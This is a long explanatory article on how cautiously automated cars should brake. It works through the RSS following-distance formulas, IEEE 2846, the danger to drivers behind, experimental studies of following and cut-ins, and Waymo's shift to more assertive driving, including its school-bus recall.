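In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that no car can guarantee its own safety. A car surrounded by others can do nothing if they steer into it, and it can only be sure of avoiding that position by staying off the road. Human drivers manage because the law requires reasonable care, which lets them make reasonable assumptions about one another. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses this idea in formulas based on five rules: don't hit someone from behind; don't cut in recklessly; treat right of way as something others give you; be careful where you can't see far; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

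RSS was meant to prevent overcaution as well as crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed, which would block traffic in most places. RSS therefore lets a car rely on other drivers to react within a set time and brake at a set rate, which builds in some of the cooperation that Trautman found missing from robots.

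For two cars travelling the same way in a single lane, the rear car has to keep at least this distance (with simpler symbols than in the original):

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Smallest safe gap between the two cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number | |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
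| *u* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| *a* | Highest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | Lowest rate at which the rear car then brakes | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest braking assumed of the front car | 8, 6 or 4 m/s² |

The formula describes an unlucky sequence. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at 8 m/s², and stops after 25 metres. The rear car takes a second to respond and accelerates during that second, covering 21.5 metres and reaching 23 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The gap at the start must therefore be at least 62.6 metres.

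Only the last term changes when the assumption about the front car changes:

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Required gap | Gap in time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 38 m | 1.9 s |
| 6 m/s² | 54 m | 2.7 s |
| 8 m/s² | 63 m | 3.1 s |
| No limit | 88 m | 4.4 s |

In the bottom row, the rear car treats every car ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic could not flow on that assumption. Even a 63-metre gap leaves plenty of room for other drivers to cut in, and each cut-in makes the gap too short again.

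When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and requires a *proper response*. The rear car may not accelerate beyond *a* during its response time, and afterwards it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If the rear car follows these rules, it can't hit the front car unless the front car brakes harder than *B* or reverses.

A developer can also shorten the gap by committing the rear car to harder braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that *b* can be higher for an automated car, since it can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Raising *b* from 4 to 8 m/s², with *B* also at 8, cuts the gap from 63 to 30 metres. Traffic flows better, but when the car ahead stops suddenly, the automated car has to brake twice as hard, and so does any car following it.

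*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) reports that Mobileye was using RSS in its own test fleet. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS as widely adopted and its safe distances as intentionally conservative.

### What IEEE 2846 standardises

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set the values in the formula, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. While the IEEE 2846 standard was in preparation, IEEE found only two such assumptions in regulation anywhere, according to its January 2022 overview. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allows an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². If *B* is 10 m/s², the gap in the example becomes 68 metres.

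IEEE 2846 lists common situations and specifies which aspects of other road users' movement developers must set limits for in each, but it leaves the values to the developers. When the automated car follows another vehicle, for instance, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for that vehicle. At a crossing, the developer must make assumptions about a pedestrian's speed, change of direction and response time. The standard can therefore apply to RSS, reachability analysis or a company's private model.

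In one of the situations, the automated car is between a vehicle ahead and a vehicle behind. For the vehicle behind, the overview lists a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time, so a developer who follows the standard has to consider how slowly the driver behind might react. But the definition of the situation excludes emergency manoeuvres, when that driver's reaction matters most, and the standard does not require the car to brake gently enough for that driver to stop.

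IEEE (2024) has since published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and check the results. IEEE warns that complying with the guide does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment to the main standard.

### The view from the car behind

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) brakes to a stop with a human driver following one second, or 13.4 metres, behind it. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 20.1 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², covering another 15.0 metres. The driver needs 35.1 metres in all and started 13.4 metres back, so the robotaxi has to travel at least 21.7 metres before it stops. If it brakes harder than about 4.1 m/s², the driver hits it.

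| Robotaxi brakes at | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Driver stops 0.8 m short |
| 5 m/s² | Collision at a closing speed of 14 mph |
| 6 m/s² | Collision at 20 mph |
| 7 m/s² | Collision at 23 mph |
| 8 m/s² | Collision at 25 mph |

Small differences in the follower's gap or reaction time change the limit considerably. If he follows 1.5 seconds behind, he can cope with braking of up to 6 m/s². At half a second, the limit is about 3 m/s². *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2025) compares stopping positions in the same way to simulate motorway crashes, but assumes that drivers without electronic warnings take 2.5 seconds to react. At that reaction time, the driver one second behind would hit a robotaxi that braked harder than about 2.5 m/s². The simulation also includes the cars further back. Each driver reacts only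 after the one ahead has reacted, so the delays add up, and the third follower may not stop in time even if the first does.

Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for these collisions. Even if he never accelerates, the formula requires him to keep about 24 metres from a car that may brake at 8 m/s², and he kept 13.4. The front car may brake at any rate up to *B*, so if *B* is 8 m/s², the robotaxi can brake that hard and get hit at 25 mph without breaking any rule. Blaming the follower doesn't make the people in either car any safer, and if he is on a motorcycle, as in the two Zoox crashes, he may be badly hurt.

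Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the front car free to brake in RSS mainly because accounting for the driver behind would make the model hard to verify. RSS calculates limits for each pair of cars separately, then applies the strictest. If a car also had to speed up for someone closing in from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at once. Resolving that conflict would require analyzing all the cars together, which takes far more computing and needs a different proof.

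RSS's rule about avoiding accidents helps the following driver only a little. It requires a car to take evasive action when another driver has failed to respond properly, as long as the action breaks none of the car's other limits. That duty begins only when the follower has used up his response time and still isn't braking. A robotaxi that brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 mph has stopped after 1.7 seconds, and by then it is too late to brake more gently. RSS also allows a car to brake at up to *B* to avoid someone ahead, because its definition of "cause" doesn't count this as causing a second accident behind.

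Althoff's method has the same gap. Pek and Althoff account for vehicles behind when the car changes lanes, but not when it stays in its lane, because the law requires followers to keep a safe distance. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that both approaches exclude behaviour for which the other party would be solely responsible. Tests of braking systems can also overlook the vehicles behind. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) criticises a test of automatic emergency braking for measuring only whether the braking car avoided what was in front of it.

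RSS does not necessarily make cars brake dangerously. A car that keeps the full 63-metre gap and brakes at 4 m/s² is easy enough to follow. Problems arise when the gap is already gone, because someone has cut in or stepped off the kerb or because the software has misjudged where another road user is going. They also arise when a developer has chosen a short gap and strong braking to keep traffic moving. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, shows that the same guarantees can hold with other braking profiles, so the proof does not require hard braking.

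### When people exceed the limits

Any safety guarantee that assumes limits on how other road users behave fails when someone exceeds those limits. Pek and Althoff argue that RSS can't provide strong guarantees because other people may not follow its common-sense rules. The same objection applies to their own method, although that method gives the car some protection by dropping an assumption once someone has broken it.

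Pedestrians can easily exceed a reasonable limit on their assumed speed. In one of the studies that IEEE collected, jaywalkers averaged 1.8 m/s but reached 4.6 m/s. Pek and Althoff's cap of 2 m/s covers the average jaywalker, who would take nearly two seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. The fastest would cross it in less than 0.8 seconds. The software can allow for that speed once it has measured it, but by then the jaywalker may be in front of the car. Raising the cap to 4.6 m/s for everyone would make the car slow down for far more people who are only walking.

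If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit, a crash does not necessarily follow. Suppose a developer sets *B* at 4 m/s² and the automated car follows 38 metres behind another car at 20 m/s. The car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car wasn't accelerating at that moment, it can still stop in time by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of the planned 4. The wrong assumption about the car ahead makes the automated car brake harder, and the driver behind has to react to that.

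That margin disappears on a slippery road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* argues that to use RSS, a car needs to know its own braking ability, the other car's and the state of the road, all of which vary widely. If wet tarmac reduces the automated car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² and the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s² on better tyres, the required gap grows from 63 to 85 metres. A fixed value cannot suit both wet and dry roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes attempts to adjust the values while driving, but objects that these methods lack a source of knowledge about the surroundings.

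Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would reply that relying on crash statistics is worse. They want automated cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving. Showing that statistically would take about 30 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after every change to the planner. A formal model lets engineers check the logic without driving those miles. This is a good argument for having a model, but showing that a particular set of limits is right requires evidence about how people drive, walk and ride.

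### Weighing harm ahead against harm behind

A planner can also treat braking as a choice under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the danger ahead is real, and *F* the harm that braking would prevent if it is. Let *q* be the probability that the car behind hits the braking car, and *R* the harm from that collision. Leaving aside discomfort and delay, braking does more good than harm if *pF* is greater than *qR*. The risk of a rear-end collision counts whether or not the danger ahead is real, because the car behind can just as easily hit a car that braked for nothing.

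Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting a pedestrian causes 100 units of harm. Hard braking would prevent 90 of them and gentle braking 50. Gentle braking never causes a rear-end collision, but hard braking has a 20% chance of causing one if someone is following closely. That collision causes 5 units of harm if the follower is in a car and 50 if the follower is on a motorcycle.

| Close behind | Hard braking is better than none if the chance of danger exceeds | Hard braking is better than gentle if the chance exceeds |
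|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| A car | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| A motorcycle | 11% | 25% |

In the earlier example, one in a thousand cyclists waiting at the kerb rode out. At that probability, hard braking does more harm than good if a car is close behind, while gentle braking is worthwhile as long as the delay does very little harm. If the chance of danger rises to 5%, the car should brake hard if the vehicle behind is another car, but only gently if it is a motorcycle. A rule based only on the road ahead would require the same braking in both cases.

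*How to Brake?* (2025) studies a version of this choice with three vehicles in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can. The third receives an electronic message about the emergency and, after a delay, also brakes as hard as it can. An algorithm trained by trial and error controls the middle vehicle, and the study calculates harm from the closing speed and the vehicles' masses in both possible collisions. A robotaxi on a city street seldom has this much information, because it can measure the distance and speed of the car behind but not whether the driver is looking at a phone.

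The comparison depends on *p*, and Wang and colleagues found that prediction systems often misjudge their own uncertainty. A tenfold error in *p* would change many of the decisions in the table. Engineers can't prove such a system safe the way they can prove an RSS response correct, and somebody has to decide how a pedestrian's injuries compare with a motorcyclist's. The pedestrian could also fairly object that she gets less protection because a stranger is riding too close to the robotaxi.

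A car can avoid much of this conflict by keeping a longer gap in front when someone is close behind. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 30 mph and responds in 0.3 seconds when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the robotaxi is 8 metres behind that car, it has to brake at 5.9 m/s², and a driver following one second behind hits it at about 20 mph. With a gap of just over 15 metres, the robotaxi can stop by braking at 4 m/s², and the driver behind can stop in time at the same rate.

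## Experiments and simulations on cautious driving

Whether a driver can stop behind a braking robotaxi depends on how closely they follow and how quickly they react. Researchers have studied following distance and reaction time in driving simulators, on test tracks and in recordings of real traffic. They have also tested how automated cars respond when someone gets in their way, and whether people take advantage of cars they expect to yield.

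### How closely people follow an automated car

Many studies find that people follow automated cars slightly more closely than they follow each other. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's recordings in which drivers stayed 2.23 seconds behind a Waymo car and 2.38 seconds behind a human driver. At 30 mph the difference is about two metres. At that speed, a driver at either distance who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time even if an ordinary car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

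The same change matters more for a driver who is already following too closely. If the driver's headway shrinks from 1 second to 0.85 seconds, the hardest braking they can cope with falls from about 4.1 to 3.8 m/s². The risk of a rear-end crash therefore depends mostly on the closest followers, and an average headway gives little information about them.

The comparison may also be unfair. *Beyond behavioural change* examines recordings from Lyft's automated cars and finds that three other differences between following an automated car and following a human driver contributed to the shorter headways: the follower's traffic state, how much the lead car's driving varied, and the lead car's other driving characteristics. A car that holds a steady speed is easier to follow closely, whether a person or a computer is driving it.

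In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 people on a simulated motorway and raised the share of automated trucks in the surrounding traffic from 20% to 80%. The proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers left longer gaps behind trucks than behind other vehicles at every truck share, so the drop came from following trucks more often rather than from driving more carefully.

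Reddy and colleagues avoided some of these problems by controlling the car in front. In a simulator in Delft, 47 drivers followed a car along a single-lane road. The car looked either ordinary or automated but was otherwise the same. Earlier in each drive, the participants had met cars that drove either like automated vehicles, keeping strictly to the speed limit and holding constant headways, or more like people.

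When the car ahead looked automated, drivers stopped about 1.5 metres closer to it. The effect on their time gap while moving was not statistically reliable, and neither was the effect of the driving style they had met earlier. The shorter stopping distance fits the crashes in which a waiting driver moved off and hit a stationary Cruise car, since a driver waiting closer has less room to notice the mistake.

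That result is fragile, though, because it only just reached statistical significance in a model that estimated 14 effects on each of five measures. Three or four of those 70 estimates would look significant by chance. A simpler comparison of the four conditions found no reliable difference in standstill distance. Drivers over 70 stopped about four metres further back than younger drivers, a much larger effect than that of the car's appearance. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, differences between drivers also accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main results. A robotaxi's planner could probably predict the driver behind better from that driver's own behaviour than from an assumption that everyone treats automated cars alike.

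### Reacting when the car ahead brakes

Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how 48 people braked behind two kinds of simulated car. One represented an automated vehicle and slowed for stop signs at a constant deceleration of 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 m/s². The other copied the speed profiles of experienced human drivers. Participants' braking differed significantly from that of the automated car but not from the human-style car's.

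Such a mismatch shrinks the gap between the cars. A driver who prefers to brake at 2 m/s², a rate that Sharma and colleagues describe as comfortable, needs 45 metres to stop from 30 mph. A car ahead that brakes at 3.25 m/s² stops in 28 metres, so the driver behind must either start with plenty of room or brake harder than he prefers.

However, the experiment did not test unexpected braking. The cars stopped at signs every 500 metres on an otherwise empty road, and participants could see each sign coming. Even the hardest stop was gentler than 3.92 m/s², the threshold NHTSA used to count hard braking by Cruise. The setup was also basic, with a single curved screen, a games-console steering wheel, no mirrors and no engine sound.

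Perception and braking take about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.5 seconds for drivers who are surprised, according to figures used in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For the driver in the example, one second behind a robotaxi at 30 mph, cutting his reaction time from 1.5 to 0.7 seconds raises the hardest robotaxi braking he can cope with from 4.1 to about 8.2 m/s². An experiment on volunteers who expect to brake could therefore make emergency braking look safe for followers when it would cause crashes on the road.

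Other features of simulators bias results in different directions. Chen and colleagues review research in which simulator drivers responded more slowly and braked less than drivers in real traffic. People wearing virtual-reality headsets tend to perceive distances as about three-quarters of their true length, which might lead them to leave too much room. Comparisons between two conditions in the same simulator are usually more trustworthy than absolute reaction times or headways.

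### Changing the threshold for braking

In *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024) varied how cautiously automated cars drove. A cyclist in a virtual-reality simulator followed each of four cars past 16 pedestrian crossings, half of them with a pedestrian waiting.

| Car | Stopped when a pedestrian was waiting | Stopped when nobody was there |
|---|---|---|
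| Conservative | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Liberal | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Inaccurate | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Perfect | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The conservative and liberal cars represent equally good sensors with different thresholds. Signal detection theory measures how well a sensor separates real dangers from false ones with a number called *d′*:

*d′* = *Z*(share of real dangers that trigger braking) − *Z*(share of false ones that do)

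*Z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve. A car that brakes for 99% of real dangers and 75% of false ones has a *d′* of 1.65, as does a car that brakes for 25% of real dangers and 1% of false ones. To cut false alarms from 75% to 25% while keeping misses at 1%, engineers would have to raise *d′* from 1.65 to 3. To cut false alarms to 1% as well, they would need a *d′* of about 4.7.

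Each time the car braked, the cyclist braked 1.0 to 1.6 seconds later and avoided hitting it. When the car failed to stop for a pedestrian, the cyclist did not stop either. If real cyclists copy the car ahead like this, a car that fails to stop exposes the pedestrian to danger from both the car and the cyclist. But the cyclist was one of the study's authors, who knew that the cars would make mistakes. The simulator also kept the car 14 to 21 metres ahead, measured between centres, until the car neared each crossing, so the experiment did not test close following. Berge and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration.

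### Simulated drivers behave as programmed

Computer simulations can cover far more braking events than experiments with volunteers, without risking injury. But researchers have to decide in advance how the simulated drivers will behave. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues gave drivers with electronic warnings a basic reaction time of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for drivers without them. At the simulation's average motorway speed of 130 km/h, a driver travels 63 metres in the extra 1.75 seconds. Much of the safety benefit they found for warnings therefore follows from the reaction times they chose.

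Assumptions about following distance can contradict the field evidence. Reddy and colleagues found only two simulations of mixed traffic in which people drove differently behind automated cars. One set the gap at 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8, and the other added up to 10 metres, assuming people would be wary. Most of the field recordings suggest that people leave shorter gaps. A simulation with the longer gaps will make sudden braking by an automated car look safer than it is.

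Models fitted to ordinary driving may also be inaccurate in an emergency. Chen and colleagues describe a simulator study in which researchers fitted four standard models to each driver and then startled the drivers with an emergency. All four models underestimated how hard people braked, so simulated following drivers may crash in some cases where real ones would stop.

### Software that was both too cautious and not cautious enough

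Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, at the University of Michigan's test site and in a simulated copy of the site. They gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so its errors came from prediction, planning or control, not from the sensors.

They checked 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and ran each test case three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six of the 14. These are some of the results:

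| Situation | Runs | Collisions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a car that then stops | 120 | 0 | Never came closer than 5.5 seconds while cruising |
| Another car cuts in | 108 | 0 | Braked at about 2 m/s² almost regardless of need |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 150 | 0 | Usually waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had left |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 99 | 78 | Braked late or apparently not at all |
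| Another car turns left across its path | 297 | 165 | Did not brake in 23 of the collisions |
| Another car turns right into its path | 216 | 6 | Did not brake in any of the collisions |
| Another car enters a roundabout | 222 | 102 | Often kept going because it had priority |

The software's caution would have been a serious nuisance on a real street. It typically followed 8.5 seconds behind the car in front. If every car left that gap, a lane could carry at most about 420 vehicles an hour, compared with around 1,600 at 2.2 seconds, the top of the range Liu and colleagues consider normal. Yet the software drove into most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

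Those collisions should have been easy to avoid. The car was travelling at only 5 m/s (11 mph), and in some of the collision runs it started more than 20 metres from the pedestrian. Braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in about six metres. When pedestrians were on a crosswalk, Autoware began braking within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody. Elsewhere it took up to 3.1 seconds, and Liu and colleagues give a reaction time for only 38 of the 99 runs, which suggests that in many of the others it never braked. Autoware may have predicted that pedestrians would cross only at marked crossings, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

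The failures to brake for turning cars had more than one cause. In 63 of the 165 left-turn collisions, the other car began to turn when Autoware was at most 1.3 metres from the point of conflict or already past it, too late for any driver to stop. Autoware braked late and much too gently in another 79, and did not brake at all in the remaining 23. Avoiding the six right-turn collisions would have required braking at 5.6 to 6.1 m/s², within the 7.06 m/s² that the test allowed for. In two of the three test cases involved, the software braked and avoided a collision in some runs but did not react in others. Liu and colleagues tested the software without examining its internal workings, so they could not tell why. Nothing suggests that it was designed to suppress braking, as Uber's was.

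Two of Autoware's mistakes in simulated traffic came from opposite assumptions about whether other drivers would obey the rules of the road. In roundabouts, it drove as if others would give way when they were supposed to, and responded only once they were in its path. At a junction, it stopped during a left turn on green and blocked the traffic behind, because its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. Including the lights in its predictions would remove this false alarm without making the car less cautious towards someone who was visibly running the light.

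In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed an estimated three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan's crash data. This probably exaggerates the gap, because the simulation counted contacts below 5 mph, many of which people never report. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The results are still useful evidence that a long following distance does not make software safe in other situations. They are weaker evidence about the danger to people behind, because the tests of following and cut-ins include only one other vehicle, which ends up in front.

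### Early and late braking on a test track

In *Will it stop?* (2026), Cellina, Donà and colleagues drove two ordinary passenger cars towards a dummy vehicle on a Dutch test track. Each car had adaptive cruise control, which maintains a set speed and following distance, and a separate emergency braking system. The cruise control braked mildly at first, sometimes well before the dummy, and stopped the car in almost every test. Emergency braking began later and went almost immediately from mild to hard. It succeeded in 16 of 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, and the test driver had to intervene in the other four.

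The emergency system was therefore less reliable and more abrupt, although the sample was small and speed alone did not explain its failures. In a further analysis of 12 runs, the car's approach speed varied about six times as much in the five failures as in the seven successes. Cellina and colleagues suspect that the driver's behaviour affected the system. They had told their drivers to steer as little as possible, because a car may treat steering as a sign that the driver is paying attention and suppress its braking. That design, like Uber's one-second delay, depends on someone being at the wheel.

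### Taking advantage of cars that yield

People have less reason to wait for a car if they know it will always stop for them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, cite a game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, which showed that taking the gap in front of such a car is other road users' best choice whatever else happens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and 1,000 by being hit.

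| | Car yields | Car does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1 | −1 |

If the car yields with probability *y*, a pedestrian's average loss from crossing is 1,000(1 − *y*). Crossing is worthwhile only if *y* is above 99.9%. She therefore has a strong reason to wait for a human driver who yields 95% of the time, but no reason to wait for a robotaxi that always yields. The robotaxi then has to stop more often, and each stop risks a rear-end collision. A developer could deter pedestrians from crossing by making the car yield less reliably, but this would put them in real danger.

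Real pedestrians may also wait out of habit or courtesy, and few could tell 99.8% from 99.95%. The available tests concern drivers, who risk less than pedestrians do.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test in which 18 people drove their own cars in a controlled setting. They encountered an ordinary car and a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, which appears automated but is secretly controlled by a person. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and left less room behind them after overtaking it. This could mean that they were exploiting the car's caution or that they trusted it to react reliably.

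Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on real roads. From 25,906 Waymo recordings, each about nine seconds long, they extracted 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained when they compared only cases at similar speeds. But 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under five metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers recklessly exploit Waymo cars.

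The drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were also going faster relative to it, which Alhuraish and colleagues interpret as a sign that they expected the Waymo to give way. But relative speed here is the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap between them was steady or growing. Pulling in ahead of a slower car is ordinary, fairly considerate driving.

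Some of the detected lane changes may also be measurement errors or vehicles drifting within their lanes. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds from crossing into the lane to settling in it, barely above the 0.5 seconds that the detection software required. Waymo's sensors have a better view of the space directly in front of the car than of gaps between other vehicles up to 75 metres away, which could bias the comparison.

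After a cut-in, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h over two seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which a driver behind would hardly notice. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars leave at least two metres of extra room when a car in the next lane might cut in. The extra room adds little time and reduces the need to brake if drivers cut in because they trust the car, but it may encourage more of them to cut in if they are taking advantage of the car's caution.

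## What happened when companies made their cars less cautious

On real streets, the closest equivalent to an experiment that changes only a car's level of caution is a software update, which changes how a whole fleet drives within days or weeks. Cruise and Zoox updated their software to reduce needless hard braking but published little about the results. More is known about Waymo, which made its robotaxis more assertive in 2025. That September, its cars began driving past stopped school buses, and in 2026 they repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo has traced some of the school-bus incidents to a change in how its software predicted the behavior of other road users. The freeway incidents are harder to attribute to reduced caution.

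### Waymo's more assertive driving

Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

The difference was easiest to see at four-way stops. In WUKY's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that a Waymo used to let the other driver go whenever the two arrived together. A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. Like human drivers, it relies on the other driver to behave reasonably and wait.

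One frequent rider told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. The cars now went around such obstacles, sometimes closer than a person would. A pedestrian was less pleased, because a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. If a car two metres from his path accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches his path in 1.4 seconds, by which time he has walked another two metres. This is safe unless he turns back, for example to pick up something he has dropped.

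Ludwick's example was a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. A human driver would cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Whether they can pass depends heavily on what the planner assumes about oncoming traffic. Suppose a robotaxi needs 30 metres to pull out, pass the truck and pull back in. At 20 mph, that takes 3.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers 45 metres in that time, so the robotaxi needs about 75 metres of clear road. If the planner has to allow for oncoming drivers at 45 mph, the robotaxi needs almost 100 metres, and on many city streets it would have to stay behind the truck.

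Some of the reported behavior is harder to defend as good driving. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it, and Bindley describes another that changed lanes without signalling. One resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign. Waymo replied that it designs its cars to stop fully and follow the rules of the road, and Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents. The U-turn may have been a side effect of the new driving style, or the car may have missed the sign.

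### Crossing dark intersections "more decisively"

During the power cut of December 2025, many Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm they could cross. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company announced an update three days later. According to Waymo, the update gives cars information about regional outages so they can cross such intersections "more decisively". The company also said it was refining its confirmation checks to suit its current scale.

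These two changes carry different risks. A car that sees no lit traffic signal may be unable to tell a power cut from a broken lamp or a blocked view. Informing it that the district has no power identifies the cause, which should remove hesitation without making the car less safe. Asking people for confirmation less often removes a safeguard, though perhaps one that rarely mattered. Neither change helps the car predict whether the driver on the cross street will take turns.

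Waymo's announcement came too soon after the power cut to include any results. If the announced change works, the cars should spend less time at each dark signal in the next large outage, without having more crashes or near misses. It would take a long time to tell from crashes alone whether the cars had become less safe. Even if they made another 7,000 crossings (the number Waymo counted on 20 December) without a crash, that would only rule out a crash rate above about one in 2,300 crossings, with 95% confidence.

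### Stopped school buses

The best-documented link between an update and a new danger is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account of why its cars drove past school buses. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses.

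Those features caused no known trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

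The cars had usually detected the school bus, since they were stopping for it. They wrongly predicted what it was about to do, and the planner let that prediction override the duty to wait. The prediction should not have mattered, because a driver has to stay stopped whatever the bus is about to do. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

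The filing does not link the August release to the push for assertiveness, although the two overlapped. But one of the main complaints about overcautious robotaxis is that they get in the way of buses, and a feature meant to prevent this caused cars to drive past children. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then kept going. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and that Atlanta's schools recorded six.

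Cars kept passing school buses after the fix, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

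In this case the car's software was suitably cautious and the person checking it was wrong. The same kind of check held up traffic at dark signals in December. Having a person confirm the software's decisions can therefore cause mistakes as well as delays.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a Waymo vehicle passed another school bus on 25 March. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

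That finding may be less bad than it sounds. If the problem began in late September, as Waymo says, and NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, the count covers about eight weeks of school before the fix and more than 35 after it. The weekly rate could have fallen by three-quarters and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. Monthly counts would show whether the rate fell, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's summary marks even the total as confidential. The same article quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, although schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires somebody to record and pursue the incident.

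### Closed freeway lanes

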